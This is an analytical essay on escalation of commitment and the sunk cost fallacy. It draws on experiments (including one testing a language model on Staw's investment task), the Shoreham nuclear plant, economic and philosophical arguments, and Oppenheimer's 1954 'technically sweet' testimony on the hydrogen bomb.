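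Feldman and Wong applied this to a version of Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question in which the participant is a vice-president who started the project, and the company has spent only half of the $10 million. In one condition, the project closes unless the vice-president authorises more money. In the other, the company has already set aside the whole budget, and the project continues unless the vice-president orders it to stop. Participants rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100.

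| Experiment | Participants | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hong Kong students | 57.2 | 39.8 |
| 2 | American online workers | 53.5 | 45.0 |
| 3 | American online workers | 49.5 | 38.9 |
| 4 (rated after a period of reflection) | | 54.3 | 44.0 |

People were more willing to continue when continuing required action than when stopping did. Pooled over the four experiments, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), although it was not statistically significant in the second experiment alone. In the first experiment, Feldman and Wong also told the people who would have to order a stop that stopping would violate a long-term commitment. This should have discouraged them from stopping, but they were still less willing to continue than the other group.

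The result complicates the common advice that a project should expire unless somebody actively renews it, since renewal just after bad news can look like a vigorous response to the problem. The advice may still be sound, because everyone in the experiments had to make a decision. In an organisation, a project can continue by default for years without anybody asking whether it should, and a renewal date at least makes somebody ask.

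When a project is going well but the reason for it no longer holds, people have no bad news to respond to. In Feldman and Wong's preliminary test, people were far less inclined to act after good results than after bad ones. If the project continues by default, this preference for leaving things alone will keep it going. This is an extrapolation, because Feldman and Wong did not test projects that had lost their reason, but the explanation doesn't require anyone to feel defensive.

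### A language model makes Staw's decisions

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to one large language model, o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Large language models learn to produce text from a vast body of human writing, so they might also have acquired human habits of judgement.

Acting alone, the model did roughly the opposite of Staw's students. The table shows how much of the $20 million it allocated, on average, to the division that had received the first investment, over 500 runs in each condition.

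| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| **Model made the first choice** | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| **A predecessor made it** | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's comparison, applied to these figures, gives a gap between bad and good results of −$9.76 million when the model was responsible and −$9.01 million when it wasn't. Responsibility moved the model another $0.75 million away from escalation. Barkett and colleagues call this behaviour rational, and it does look sensible, although their materials, like Staw's, did not include what either division would earn from more money. The model may also have recognised the exercise, since published papers have described it for decades.

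Their next study is harder to interpret. The model advised a vice-president who proposed either to reinvest in the original division or to switch to the other. It never supported reinvesting in a division that was doing badly, which is the result Barkett and colleagues emphasise. But when the division was recovering and the vice-president wanted to reinvest, the model supported the plan in only 5.6 per cent of runs. When the division was failing and the vice-president wanted to switch to the healthier one, the recorded support was 12.6 per cent. A sensible adviser would have backed both of these plans. Either the model reasoned very differently as an adviser than as an investor, or the scoring did not capture its advice.

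In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, and in every run the first investment had turned out badly. Copies that decided together as peers escalated in 99.2 per cent of runs (249 of 251), compared with 46.2 per cent (115 of 249) when one decided and the other only advised. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) had complained that research on human escalation looked only at individuals, although groups make most of the important decisions in politics and business.

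The escalation rates in the two conditions were far apart, at 0.462 and 0.992, and Barkett and colleagues argue that agents deliberating together may reinforce each other's mistakes. But they didn't test a single copy working through the same three rounds alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the escalation came from having a partner. The paper also reports the same two numbers as the average share of money given to one division in each condition. With groups of almost equal size, these shares would average about 0.73, but the reported overall average is 0.487. It is therefore uncertain how much money the pairs put into the failing division.

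In the final study, the model was told it was a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was now declining while the other gained ground. The vice-president's stock options depended on the declining division, their job was at risk, and they were going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model was also asked to weigh sunk costs, reputation and legacy. Over 2,000 runs, it gave the declining division an average of 68.95 per cent of $50 million, or about $34.5 million.

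Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but an even split is only a guess at what the model would have done without the pressures. They did not test the same prompt without them or add them one at a time. Some of the pressures also give the executive a reason to favour one division. An executive with stock options in a division stands to gain if it recovers, so the model could simply have been acting on the self-interest of the character it was playing, whose interests the prompt had spelled out. The results do not show that the model has a reputation to protect or feels a need to protect one.

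Two thousand runs of one prompt on one model measure precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but they don't capture the differences in experience and temperament found among 2,000 people. The study does show that the same model can abandon a failing investment in one setting and invest heavily in it in another, so a reassuring result from a simple test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a more elaborate role. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that other models, including later ones, may behave differently.

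### Forces that belong to the organisation

A director who loses faith in a project may still be unable to stop it. The staff need their jobs, suppliers have contracts, and other departments have made plans that depend on it. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw developed an account of escalation in organisations that groups these pressures and the director's own motives under four headings.

- **Project** forces are features of the work itself, such as a large expected payoff, a long wait before any return, or a high cost of closing down.
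- **Psychological** forces act on the individuals who decide. They include self-justification and the pull of money already spent.
- **Social** forces come from other people's expectations. A leader may have defended the project in public, or may work among people who admire persistence.
- **Structural** forces come from the organisation. A project acquires staff, budgets and political allies, and eventually people may find it hard to imagine the organisation without it.

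Ross and Staw expected different factors to sustain a project at different stages. An organisation starts a project because its prospects look good. When the results disappoint, psychological and social forces keep people committed, and by the time there is no longer a good case for the project, the organisation may be too dependent on it to stop. That would explain how organisations can continue a project despite bad news for much longer than students in experiments keep backing a failing division.

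The last two kinds of force can act on a project even when it isn't failing. A laboratory whose device works may have more staff and allies than one whose device doesn't, so it may be harder to close once the reason for building the device has gone.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw used the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York, to study such forces. The Long Island Lighting Company, the local electricity supplier, announced the plant in 1966 and expected it to cost about $75 million. Project forces are enough to explain the decision at that stage, because demand for electricity was growing and utilities across the United States were ordering reactors.

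Before building began, the company enlarged the planned reactor from about 540 to about 820 megawatts, and local opponents prolonged the licensing hearings. The company had hoped to be generating power by 1973, but it only received its construction permit that year. Costs then rose as the builders fell behind schedule and federal regulators changed the safety rules, especially after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. By the end of the decade, the expected cost had passed a billion dollars.

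Psychological and social forces could both have influenced the executives by then, since they had defended the plant in hearings and to customers for more than ten years. But a company can also end up in this position by sensibly comparing costs and benefits using a bad estimate. Suppose a project that would bring a benefit of 50 always seems to need another 20 to finish, so continuing looks right every time. If each 20 completes only half of the remaining work, the company can spend 100 over five rounds and still not be finished, although every decision was correct on the figures it had. The mistake is to trust the latest estimate after several others have proved far too low. People with no reputation at stake could make the same mistake, though those who had staked theirs on the plant had more reason to believe the optimistic figure.

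The most serious obstacle was evacuation planning rather than cost. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required plans for evacuating people near a reactor. Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in a plan. Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, supported the county. By then the plant was nearly complete, but most of the possible harm was still to come. The company and the county were both weighing future consequences, but they disagreed about how much the danger to residents should count and who had the right to decide.

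By 1984, the company was close to bankruptcy, and it appointed a new chief executive, William Catacosinos. He had sat on the company's board but hadn't chosen the plant in 1966, and he continued to seek a licence for Shoreham for several years. This suggests that responsibility for the original decision wasn't the main reason the project continued, since a new leader would have been well placed to end it.

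Structural forces explain his position better. A regulated utility recovers the cost of a power station by charging its customers, with the approval of a state commission. The company has a strong case for charging them for a plant that goes into service, while its shareholders may have to bear the cost of an abandoned one. The billions already spent were therefore not entirely sunk for the company, which could hope to recover some of them by opening the plant. For the region as a whole the money was gone either way, and opening the plant could only change who paid.

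The company ran the reactor at low power from 1985, which made parts of it radioactive and added to the cost of dismantling it. In 1989, the company agreed with the state to give up the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial service. Federal regulators had granted it a full operating licence that spring. A state authority took over the plant for one dollar, and in return the state supported higher electricity rates that would let the company recover much of its investment.

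This sequence fits Ross and Staw's account, but one case cannot test it. Their four headings cover almost anything that might keep a project going, so almost any case would fit. The terms of the 1989 agreement are more specific evidence about the last years. The company gave up a finished, licensed plant once it could recover much of its money without running it, which suggests that by then its finances mattered more than anybody's wish to have been right in 1966.

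## When past investment is a good reason to continue

The Long Island Lighting Company had a financial reason to want Shoreham running, whatever its executives felt about the original decision. Some economists and philosophers go further and argue that money and effort already spent can be a sound reason to continue, and that much of the behaviour psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy is reasonable.

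### What earlier spending reveals and what it rules out

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people can rationally respond to past spending because it carries information, because it affects their reputation, or because they have limited money and time. In the simplest case, limited money, an organisation that has spent 80 of a budget of 100 can still pay 20 to finish, but can no longer pay 50 to start something better. The forward-looking comparison already includes this effect, because the spending has lowered the value of stopping.

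Past spending is evidence of a project's value when people have forgotten why they began it, which is the idea behind Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics* (2011). Suppose a new director inherits two unfinished projects without files. Each will cost another 20 to finish. Earlier directors spent 80 on one and 10 on the other. If those directors were sensible, they expected a benefit of more than 100 from the first and more than 30 from the second, so the first is the better bet.

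The argument assumes that the earlier directors judged well and that the new one can't find out what they knew. It also fails when the reason for a project no longer applies. The 80 shows how strongly the founders believed in their purpose, but not whether that purpose still exists.

It can also be worth keeping a project going until people know whether finishing it is worthwhile. In the original worked example, once the group had spent 80, the benefit had to exceed 30 to justify finishing. Suppose the benefit is equally likely to be 10 or 40. The average is 25, so finishing now is worth −5. But suppose the group can keep its staff and equipment together for a year at a cost of 1, and will know the benefit by then. It would finish only if the benefit turned out to be 40, so it has an even chance of gaining 10, and waiting is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Closing the project is worth 0, because even a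 benefit of 40 would not justify spending the full 100 to rebuild it later.

This supports a pause with a known question and a date for the answer, but not building at full speed in the meantime. Finishing a hazardous project is also often irreversible. A group can return later to a device it left unfinished, but it can't make people forget how to build one. So the value of keeping options open may favour stopping short of completion.

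### Managers who hide a wrong guess

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models rational managers who keep bad projects going to protect their reputations. Each manager chooses between two projects, and future conditions determine which is better. Talented managers are more likely to foresee those conditions. Managers who don't foresee them have to guess, and they learn partway through whether they guessed right. They can then switch projects, at a cost. Employers later see who switched, but not what each manager knew or when.

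Take 100 managers, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| | Talented | Untalented |
|---|---|---|
| Foresaw the right project | 40 | 20 |
| Guessed right | 5 | 15 |
| Guessed wrong | 5 | 15 |

Suppose all 20 managers who guessed wrong switch. Only 5 of them, or 25 per cent, are talented, compared with 45 of the 80 who stay, or 56 per cent. If employers would pay 100 for a manager they knew to be untalented and 200 for one they knew to be talented, with proportionate pay in between, a manager who switches will earn 125 and one who stays 156.25. Switching therefore costs a manager 31.25 in future pay. If switching raises the project's income by only 20, a manager who guessed wrong is better off staying.

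Once they all stay, staying is weaker evidence of talent. Employers now see 100 managers who stayed, half of them talented, and pay each one 150. But a manager who switched would still reveal a late discovery and earn 125. Switching would mean losing 25 to gain 20, so nobody switches, and 20 managers knowingly continue with the wrong project.

With these numbers, everyone who guessed wrong switches if the gain exceeds 31.25, and nobody does if it is below 25. If the gain is 28, about 54 per cent of them switch. (Unlike in this example, employers in the original model also see how the projects turn out.) The problem disappears if employers are already almost certain how talented a manager is, or if they see what the manager saw. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The role of information asymmetry in escalation phenomena*, report experiments in which such private information was a key factor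 in when people escalated.

Kanodia and his colleagues suggest an extension in which a discovery looks worse the later it comes. Managers would then switch readily at the start and refuse near the end, when they have also spent more. To an outsider this would look like a sunk-cost effect, although no manager gave any weight to the money already spent.

The model explains why managers persist but doesn't justify it. In the example, total pay is 15,000 whether the managers who guessed wrong switch or stay. By staying, those 20 gain 500 between them at the expense of the other 80, and their projects lose 400 that switching would have saved. These managers own their projects, so they bear that loss themselves. A salaried director spending someone else's budget would have less reason to switch.

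A reputation for finishing is different because other people benefit from it. Suppliers and staff can plan around a group that completes what it starts, and *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) gives this kind of signal as one reason to honour a past investment. But if a group finishes a dangerous project that no longer has a purpose, people living nearby also learn that the group doesn't stop when it should.

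### Philosophers on honouring past effort

The philosopher Robert Bass begins with a standard argument for ignoring sunk costs. Two couples are driving to a resort, and both would rather be at home. One couple has paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit. The other started with $100 less. The couples now have the same money, wishes and prospects, so they should make the same choice.

Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, points out that the reasoning against honouring sunk costs would also condemn keeping some promises. Someone who has made a promise to a dying person, with no witnesses, faces the same future as someone who hasn't, so by that reasoning even a small gain would justify breaking it. If the reply is that the first person values being a promise-keeper, someone else can value being a person who honours sunk costs. Bass concludes that the standard theory of choice is incomplete, and suggests that completing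 a half-written symphony, for example, may create a whole worth more than its separate parts.

His argument shows that the past can matter, but not that spending matters in the way a promise does. A promise gives somebody a claim, and that person can release the promiser once the promise no longer serves its purpose. Money spent on a project doesn't by itself give anyone a claim, and the people a hazardous project might hurt were usually never promised that it would be finished.

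Robert Nozick defended honouring sunk costs in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He argued that people who expect temptation to weaken their resolve can use their tendency to feel bound by what they have paid, for instance by buying an expensive gym membership so that they will exercise. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, maintains that the economists' doctrine of ignoring sunk costs "emerges unscathed". Nozick gives people a reason to have the habit of honouring sunk costs, but that may not be a reason to act on it in a particular case. His argument also concerns changes of mood, whereas a group whose reason for a project has lapsed has learned something new. Its leaders may nevertheless treat doubts as a loss of nerve.

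Nozick also thought that an act can have symbolic utility, or value that comes from what it stands for. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (Cooper, 2008) connects the idea with Frank Ramsey's 1926 work on the foundations of expected utility. Finishing a dead colleague's work might have such value because it expresses loyalty. But stopping can be symbolic too, since abandoning a weapon may express a commitment to the people it would have killed.

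Thomas Kelly (2004), in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*, argues that what people do now can change the significance of what others did before. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), quotes one of his examples, a preference that other people's sacrifices for a valuable goal should "not be in vain". If later events partly determine what a sacrifice was worth, and it is reasonable to care about that, someone may have a logical, forward-looking reason to finish the work. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, reaches a similar view with a different argument. He argues that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but that an investment isn't sunk while people can still change its significance.

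Not every past cost is a sacrifice that someone can redeem. In *Sunk Costs*, a discussion of Kelly's paper, Brian Weatherson (2004) uses the example of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. It is hard to see whose sacrifice the team redeemed by playing him.

Kelly's argument also depends on the goal, because in his account finishing honours a sacrifice by helping to achieve what the person made it for. If people gave years to meeting a threat that has since disappeared, finishing the device can't make those years contribute to meeting it. Following the argument could also strengthen it. In a war, for example, every death would add to the case for continuing, and continuing would cause more deaths. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a limit on how much past sacrifice can justify.

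Ryan Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, suggests a less noble motive for continuing. His first premise is that people feel bound by past costs when continuing would help them hide a "diachronic misfortune", which they suffer when their decisions, taken together, leave them worse off than other decisions would have. Someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and stays home has plainly suffered one, but if they go, they can pretend they wanted to go all along. A camper who rents a raincoat for a weekend that turns out dry feels no pull to wear it, because everyone can see that it isn't raining, so wearing it wouldn't hide the misfortune.

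Doody's second premise is that people reasonably want to hide a lost bet or a change of mind, because others choose partners who seem reliable and either one makes a person look less so. Through social evolution, he argues, people have come to want a flattering story for its own sake, as they want sweet food whether or not it contains sugar. If a desire is reasonable and nothing outweighs it, acting on it isn't irrational. Some readers will object that the person is then protecting their image, not honouring the cost. Doody replies that the past spending is what puts the image at risk. If honouring sunk costs means something narrower, he doubts that anyone does it. He accepts that honouring sunk costs would be irrational for someone who wanted only to make money.

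Doody's conclusion holds only while nothing outweighs the desire, and in a hazardous project the risk to other people easily could. Concealment is also a problem because the people at risk need to know that the project's reason has gone. Doody cites some evidence, which he calls scant, that the sunk cost effect shrinks when everyone can see that continuing is worse than never having started, so making that comparison public may help. Kanodia and his colleagues' model supports the same remedy, since managers have nothing to hide once their employers have the same information. A project's leaders can still avoid this scrutiny by announcing a new purpose, which can be hard to disprove.

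### When other people bear the harm

In the original worked example, finishing the project brings a benefit of 25, but it costs another 20 and has an expected harm of 10, so it is worth −5 to everyone together. If the owner receives the whole benefit and pays the remaining cost but bears only a tenth of the expected harm, finishing is worth 4 to the owner.

| Benefit | Worth of finishing to the owner | Worth of finishing to everyone |
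|---|---|---|
| 15 | −6 | −15 |
| 25 | 4 | −5 |
| 35 | 14 | 5 |

Finishing is rational for the owner but leaves people as a whole worse off. This can happen even if the owner isn't proud, attached to the project or confused about sunk costs. The same is true for any benefit between 21 and 30. At a benefit of 25, the owner would stop only if they had to bear more than half of the harm.

This explanation predicts different behavior than a psychological bias does. An owner who had received the unfinished project as a gift would also finish it. Advice about sunk costs would not change the decision, but legal liability for the harm could. The same owner would also start new hazardous projects too readily, because a project would be worth starting for the owner if its benefit exceeded 101, but worth starting for everyone combined only if it exceeded 110.

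The gap between a company's interests and the public's can widen when the original reason for a project disappears. If a company builds a device to protect the public from a threat and the threat disappears, the public no longer benefits, but little may change for the company, which may keep its contract, prestige and sales.

Competition can have a similar effect, and *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that it probably explains many convincing cases in organisations. Suppose a rival has an 80 per cent chance of finishing and causing the same harm anyway. Stopping then prevents an expected harm of 2, so finishing is worth 25 − 20 − 2 = 3 even to an owner who cares about all of the harm. If the rival reasons the same way, both finish, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would have achieved little.

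### What an observer needs to know

To judge whether continuing a project was escalation, an observer has to compare the costs and benefits that still lay ahead, as they appeared at the time. Lifetime totals can make either continuing or stopping look better than it was. Doody describes experiments by Chip Heath in which people abandoned projects because the total cost had come to exceed the value, even when abandoning them might lose more. Someone might buy a house to renovate, see the market fall, and sell it unrenovated at a greater loss than if they had finished the work, and an observer who counts the purchase price would mistakenly approve of the sale.

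What the people in charge knew also matters. If the bad news hadn't reached them, they were uninformed. If it had reached only them, they may have been hiding it, and the observer should ask who would have thought less of them for stopping. If they say they were waiting for more evidence, they should be able to name the question, the date by which they expected an answer and how much they slowed the work in the meantime.

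The observer then needs to know the gains and losses for the decision-makers themselves, as well as for everyone. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov's meta-analysis of work on information systems, separates a rational model of escalation from an irrational one, and which model applies affects the remedy. If continuing benefited those who decided, a new director with the same incentives would probably have done the same. If it harmed them too, self-justification or the pull of past spending becomes a more plausible explanation.

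Even then, the observer has to show that the past spending made a difference, meaning that the same people would not have continued if they had been given the project in its current state for nothing. Nobody can run that test on a historical decision, but the observer can look at how those people treated other projects on which they had spent little. Where the records don't settle the matter, the observer can say that the project continued after the original reason for it had gone, but not why.

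## What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

Some people join a hazardous project without having spent anything on it or helped to start it. Robert Oppenheimer offered an explanation in April 1954, when he told a government board that scientists go ahead with an idea once they see that it is "technically sweet". The board was deciding whether he could keep his access to secret documents. He was mainly talking about the hydrogen bomb, which he had advised the government not to build, though writers often quote the phrase as a confession about the atomic bomb. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used it to explain his own work.

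### Two remarks at the hearing

From 1947 to 1952, Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In October 1949, the committee opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead anyway. In December 1953, the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information and included his opposition to the bomb in its charges against him. A hearing on the charges opened on 12 April 1954.

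He made the remark on the second day, while his own lawyer was questioning him. Explaining the committee's opposition, he said he could hardly imagine its report having the same tone if the members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. In his judgement, people who see something "technically sweet" simply "go ahead and do it", and they debate its use only after it has worked. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making. He added that some members might not agree about the report.

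The passage is on page 266 of the second volume of the transcript. The government published a censored version in 1954, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* reports the release of the complete text.

He returned to the subject on 16 April, after questions about a letter he had received from the chemist Glenn Seaborg and one he had written to James Conant, the president of Harvard, both members of the committee. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, and said it was therefore possible to argue also that the country did not want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The remaining problem, he said, was the military, political and humane one of what to do with the weapon once the country had it.

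The second remark is narrower than the first. "That" seems to refer to whether the programme made technical sense, so Oppenheimer may have meant only that nobody could still call the design bad. More awkwardly, he also admitted that the moral argument of 1949 had relied on the technical one.

### What the committee wrote in October 1949

In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Within weeks, the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were pressing for a hydrogen bomb, which would release energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei and might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) follows the argument over the hydrogen bomb through the letters, diaries and minutes of the people who took part.

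Oppenheimer disliked the campaign but did not at first oppose the weapon outright. On 21 October, he wrote to Conant that he wasn't sure "the miserable thing will work", or that anyone could deliver it except by ox cart, but that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He worried most that the country would come to rely on it "as the way to save the country and the peace".

Nine days later, he signed a report against it. The committee objected that no experiment short of a full test would reveal much, that the bomb might do no more damage per dollar than atomic bombs, and that it would carry the policy of killing civilians much further. But the members thought it had a better than even chance of working within five years.

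Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex calling on the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and argued that atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet attack. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made renunciation depend on a pledge by other nations. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

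As Galison and Bernstein point out, these moral objections went further than the technical ones. If using the bomb would be close to genocide, a design that works better is a reason to object more strongly, so the members who believed this would have had no obvious reason to soften their report on learning of a better design.

Oppenheimer's testimony makes more sense if the moral argument was partly Conant's. Conant had told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body", and several participants remembered Conant as the leader of the opposition. In a 1957 interview, Oppenheimer suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake. His 1954 account of how a better design would have affected them may therefore have been accurate for himself but not for Conant.

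### From the 1949 design to the 1951 idea

Fusion in a bomb needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. The plan in 1949 was to use an atomic bomb to ignite some deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and let the burning spread through the rest. As early as February 1944, scientists at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly. Adding tritium, a much rarer form of hydrogen, would make the fuel easier to ignite. But tritium had to come from nuclear reactors, which could otherwise have made plutonium for atomic bombs.

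In December 1949 Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, compared the hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs. It would release about 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but destroy only 100 times the area, because the area destroyed grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. Against any realistic target, he thought, 30 atomic bombs could do the same job. Each hydrogen bomb would use the nuclear material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have supplied four more, for a total of eight. After allowing for the extra time and effort, DuBridge estimated that a hydrogen bomb would destroy only two or three times as much area as atomic bombs made with the same resources.

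The comparison became much less favorable to the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Estimates of the tritium needed rose sharply, and calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the burning would die out. In November, Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that making one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones. That was at least three times as many as DuBridge's measure allowed.

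Early in 1951, Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work. In the resulting design, radiation from an atomic bomb would compress the hydrogen fuel to a very high density, whereas earlier designs had relied on heating it. Nuclei collide more often in dense fuel, so more of it can burn before it cools. The two men reported the idea in March, and by 4 April Teller had worked out a new type of bomb on paper. Oppenheimer told the board that these were inventions and not discoveries, and that he couldn't explain why nobody had thought of them earlier. The United States set off the first bomb of this kind in November 1952.

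The new design was elegant, comparatively cheap and likely to work, and "technically sweet" could refer to any of these qualities. The phrase therefore has at least three possible meanings. Oppenheimer may have been describing how scientists behave when they see a beautiful solution. He may have meant that if the United States could build the weapon, the Soviet Union could too, which changed the question of whether to build it. Or he may have been giving the board the explanation most likely to excuse him.

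### Whether a beautiful solution wins scientists over

If scientists pursue whatever is technically sweet, they should be drawn to projects with elegant ideas and avoid those with ugly ones. Some of the evidence fits. Teller recalled that only three senior physicists worked on the hydrogen bomb between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months. Work at Los Alamos sped up once he and Ulam had their idea, and Teller reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported this new approach" at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951. Galison and Bernstein write that some physicists found the new bomb attractive for purely technical reasons, though they name none there.

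A promising design also brings in people who aren't fascinated by it, because engineers have much more to do once a bomb might work. But the design can't be given sole credit for the increase in work after the quiet years before 1950, since Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb and the Korean War also came after those years.

Several scientists worked hard on the hydrogen bomb while its design was failing. Ulam remembered that the bad results once drove Teller to tears, but Teller kept going. At a committee meeting in the autumn of 1950, Teller "could offer little more than determination", according to the Commission's official history. Fermi had called the weapon evil, but in 1950 he went to Los Alamos and did some of the calculations that counted against the design. The physicist John Wheeler did not want to join the project and put off deciding until Niels Bohr asked him over breakfast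 whether he thought Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb.

Wheeler tried to recruit people by appealing to both the danger of war and the interest of the physics. In March 1951, he told Richard Feynman that he put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more, but Feynman declined. He argued to the head of Princeton's physics department that graduate students would hardly find a war project with a better range of ideas.

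Ulam came closest to the attitude that Oppenheimer described. He later wrote that he had never felt it was immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena", and that whether the bomb was worth having was a separate question. He also thought it wrong to start projects that might have horrible ends, but believed that once such a possibility existed, it was better to find out whether it was real. This argument supports doing the calculations before deciding about the weapon, whether or not the answer is elegant.

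Oppenheimer's own example was the atomic bomb. He thought nobody had opposed making it, which was nearly true. Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientist challenged its development before Germany's defeat, and that doubts spread only shortly before Hiroshima. One exception was Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos before Germany surrendered.

But the example is weaker evidence than Oppenheimer suggested. The scientists shared an urgent reason to build the atomic bomb, so their agreement doesn't show that the problem's attraction overcame any doubts. The wartime hydrogen bomb is a better test. Los Alamos knew by early 1944 that the design was in trouble, and nobody needed the weapon to beat Germany. Yet Galison and Bernstein found no Los Alamos scientist who voiced moral, scientific or strategic doubts about pursuing it. In September 1944, Oppenheimer urged Washington to pursue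 the subject after the war "with vigor and diligence". In June 1945, a panel consisting of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton put thermonuclear weapons first on its list of recommendations. These scientists had set the moral questions aside even though the design was not technically sweet.

### Whether a rival could build it too

A workable American design was evidence that the Soviet Union could find one too. Soviet scientists had worked out the essentials by the spring of 1954 and tested a bomb based on them in 1955. A person could therefore oppose the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and support it in 1951 without contradiction, provided they changed their mind because of what the Soviet Union might build and not because the design itself appealed to them.

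The forward-looking comparison shows the difference. If the project succeeds only with some probability, and most of the harm comes from the finished weapon, then

> worth of going on = chance of success × (benefit − harm) − remaining cost

Suppose the remaining cost is 10 and the finished bomb carries an expected harm of 50. Its benefit is 30 if the rival never gets a bomb and 80 if the rival does. Stopping is worth 0.

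| Situation | Chance the design works | Estimated chance the rival gets the bomb | Benefit minus harm | Worth of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor design | 50% | 20% | −10 | −15 |
| Better design, same view of the rival | 90% | 20% | −10 | −19 |
| Better design, rival now thought likely to succeed | 90% | 80% | 20 | 8 |

In the second row, the better design makes the project less worthwhile, because it makes a harmful weapon more likely. Only the new view of the rival justifies going on. But for someone who thought from the beginning that the benefit outweighed the harm, the better chance of success could be enough.

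Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, largely fits the pattern in the table. When Teller tried to recruit him in October 1949, Bethe talked at length with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that even winning a war fought with hydrogen bombs would not leave a world they wanted to preserve. In February 1950, Bethe told the director of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was morally wrong and unwise, though he might change his mind if war broke out. That month he also said publicly that the only reason to build it was that the Soviet Union might get it first and force the United States to surrender.

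After war broke out in Korea in June, Bethe reluctantly agreed to advise the project, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. He joined fully after the 1951 discovery. He had stated both of his conditions in public or in writing more than a year before the design became technically sweet. His hope that the bomb was impossible suggests that he was not drawn in by the beauty of the problem.

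Fermi recommended work on the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from early 1947 and called it evil in October 1949. On the Saturday of that October weekend, he thought the country should explore and build the weapon but leave open whether to use it. On the Sunday, he and Rabi wrote that the country should not develop it if other nations would make the same promise. At the 1954 hearing, he explained that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", because he had thought it might be easier to ban something that did not yet exist. He had wanted to have the argument before the technical success, not after it as in Oppenheimer's remark.

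Galison and Bernstein divide the history into stages, with turning points at the end of the war, the failure of international control, the Soviet atomic test and the war in Korea. These were all political events that came before the new design. But they conclude that the design then united the scientists who knew about it, which in Bethe's case they attribute to the race with the Soviet Union.

This explanation fits Oppenheimer less well. Neither of his remarks mentions the Soviet Union, and the annex he signed in 1949 had advised against the bomb even if the Soviet Union built one. That weekend, he told Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build the weapon if the United States did, and wouldn't otherwise. A workable design would have weakened that prediction, but it wouldn't have answered the annex's argument that atomic bombs were a sufficient reply.

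### Testimony from a man on trial

Oppenheimer had good reason to stress the technical side of his opposition. Moral opposition to the weapon might have made him look unreliable to a board that was judging his loyalty, while rejecting a poor design and then welcoming a good one made him look like a careful adviser. His account also made the moral language of 1949 sound as if it had depended on the state of the physics.

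Oppenheimer had technical doubts about the bomb long before the hearing. They appear in his letter to Conant, written more than four years earlier, along with the statement that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. In 1957 he said he should not have gone along with Conant, which also suggests that he had not invented the doubts for the hearing. The hearing was over by then, although he still had a reputation to repair. His testimony did leave out some of the letter's emphasis. In the letter he had worried about depending on the bomb as well as about whether it would work.

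The remark was also a rather clumsy defence. Oppenheimer would have been safer saying that the facts had changed and he had changed his advice. Instead he told the board that scientists build first and argue later, and volunteered that his former colleagues might contradict him about the report. The board had told witnesses that it would keep their testimony confidential, so he was not speaking for the newspapers. He most likely believed what he said about himself, stated it too generally, and chose it partly because it helped him.

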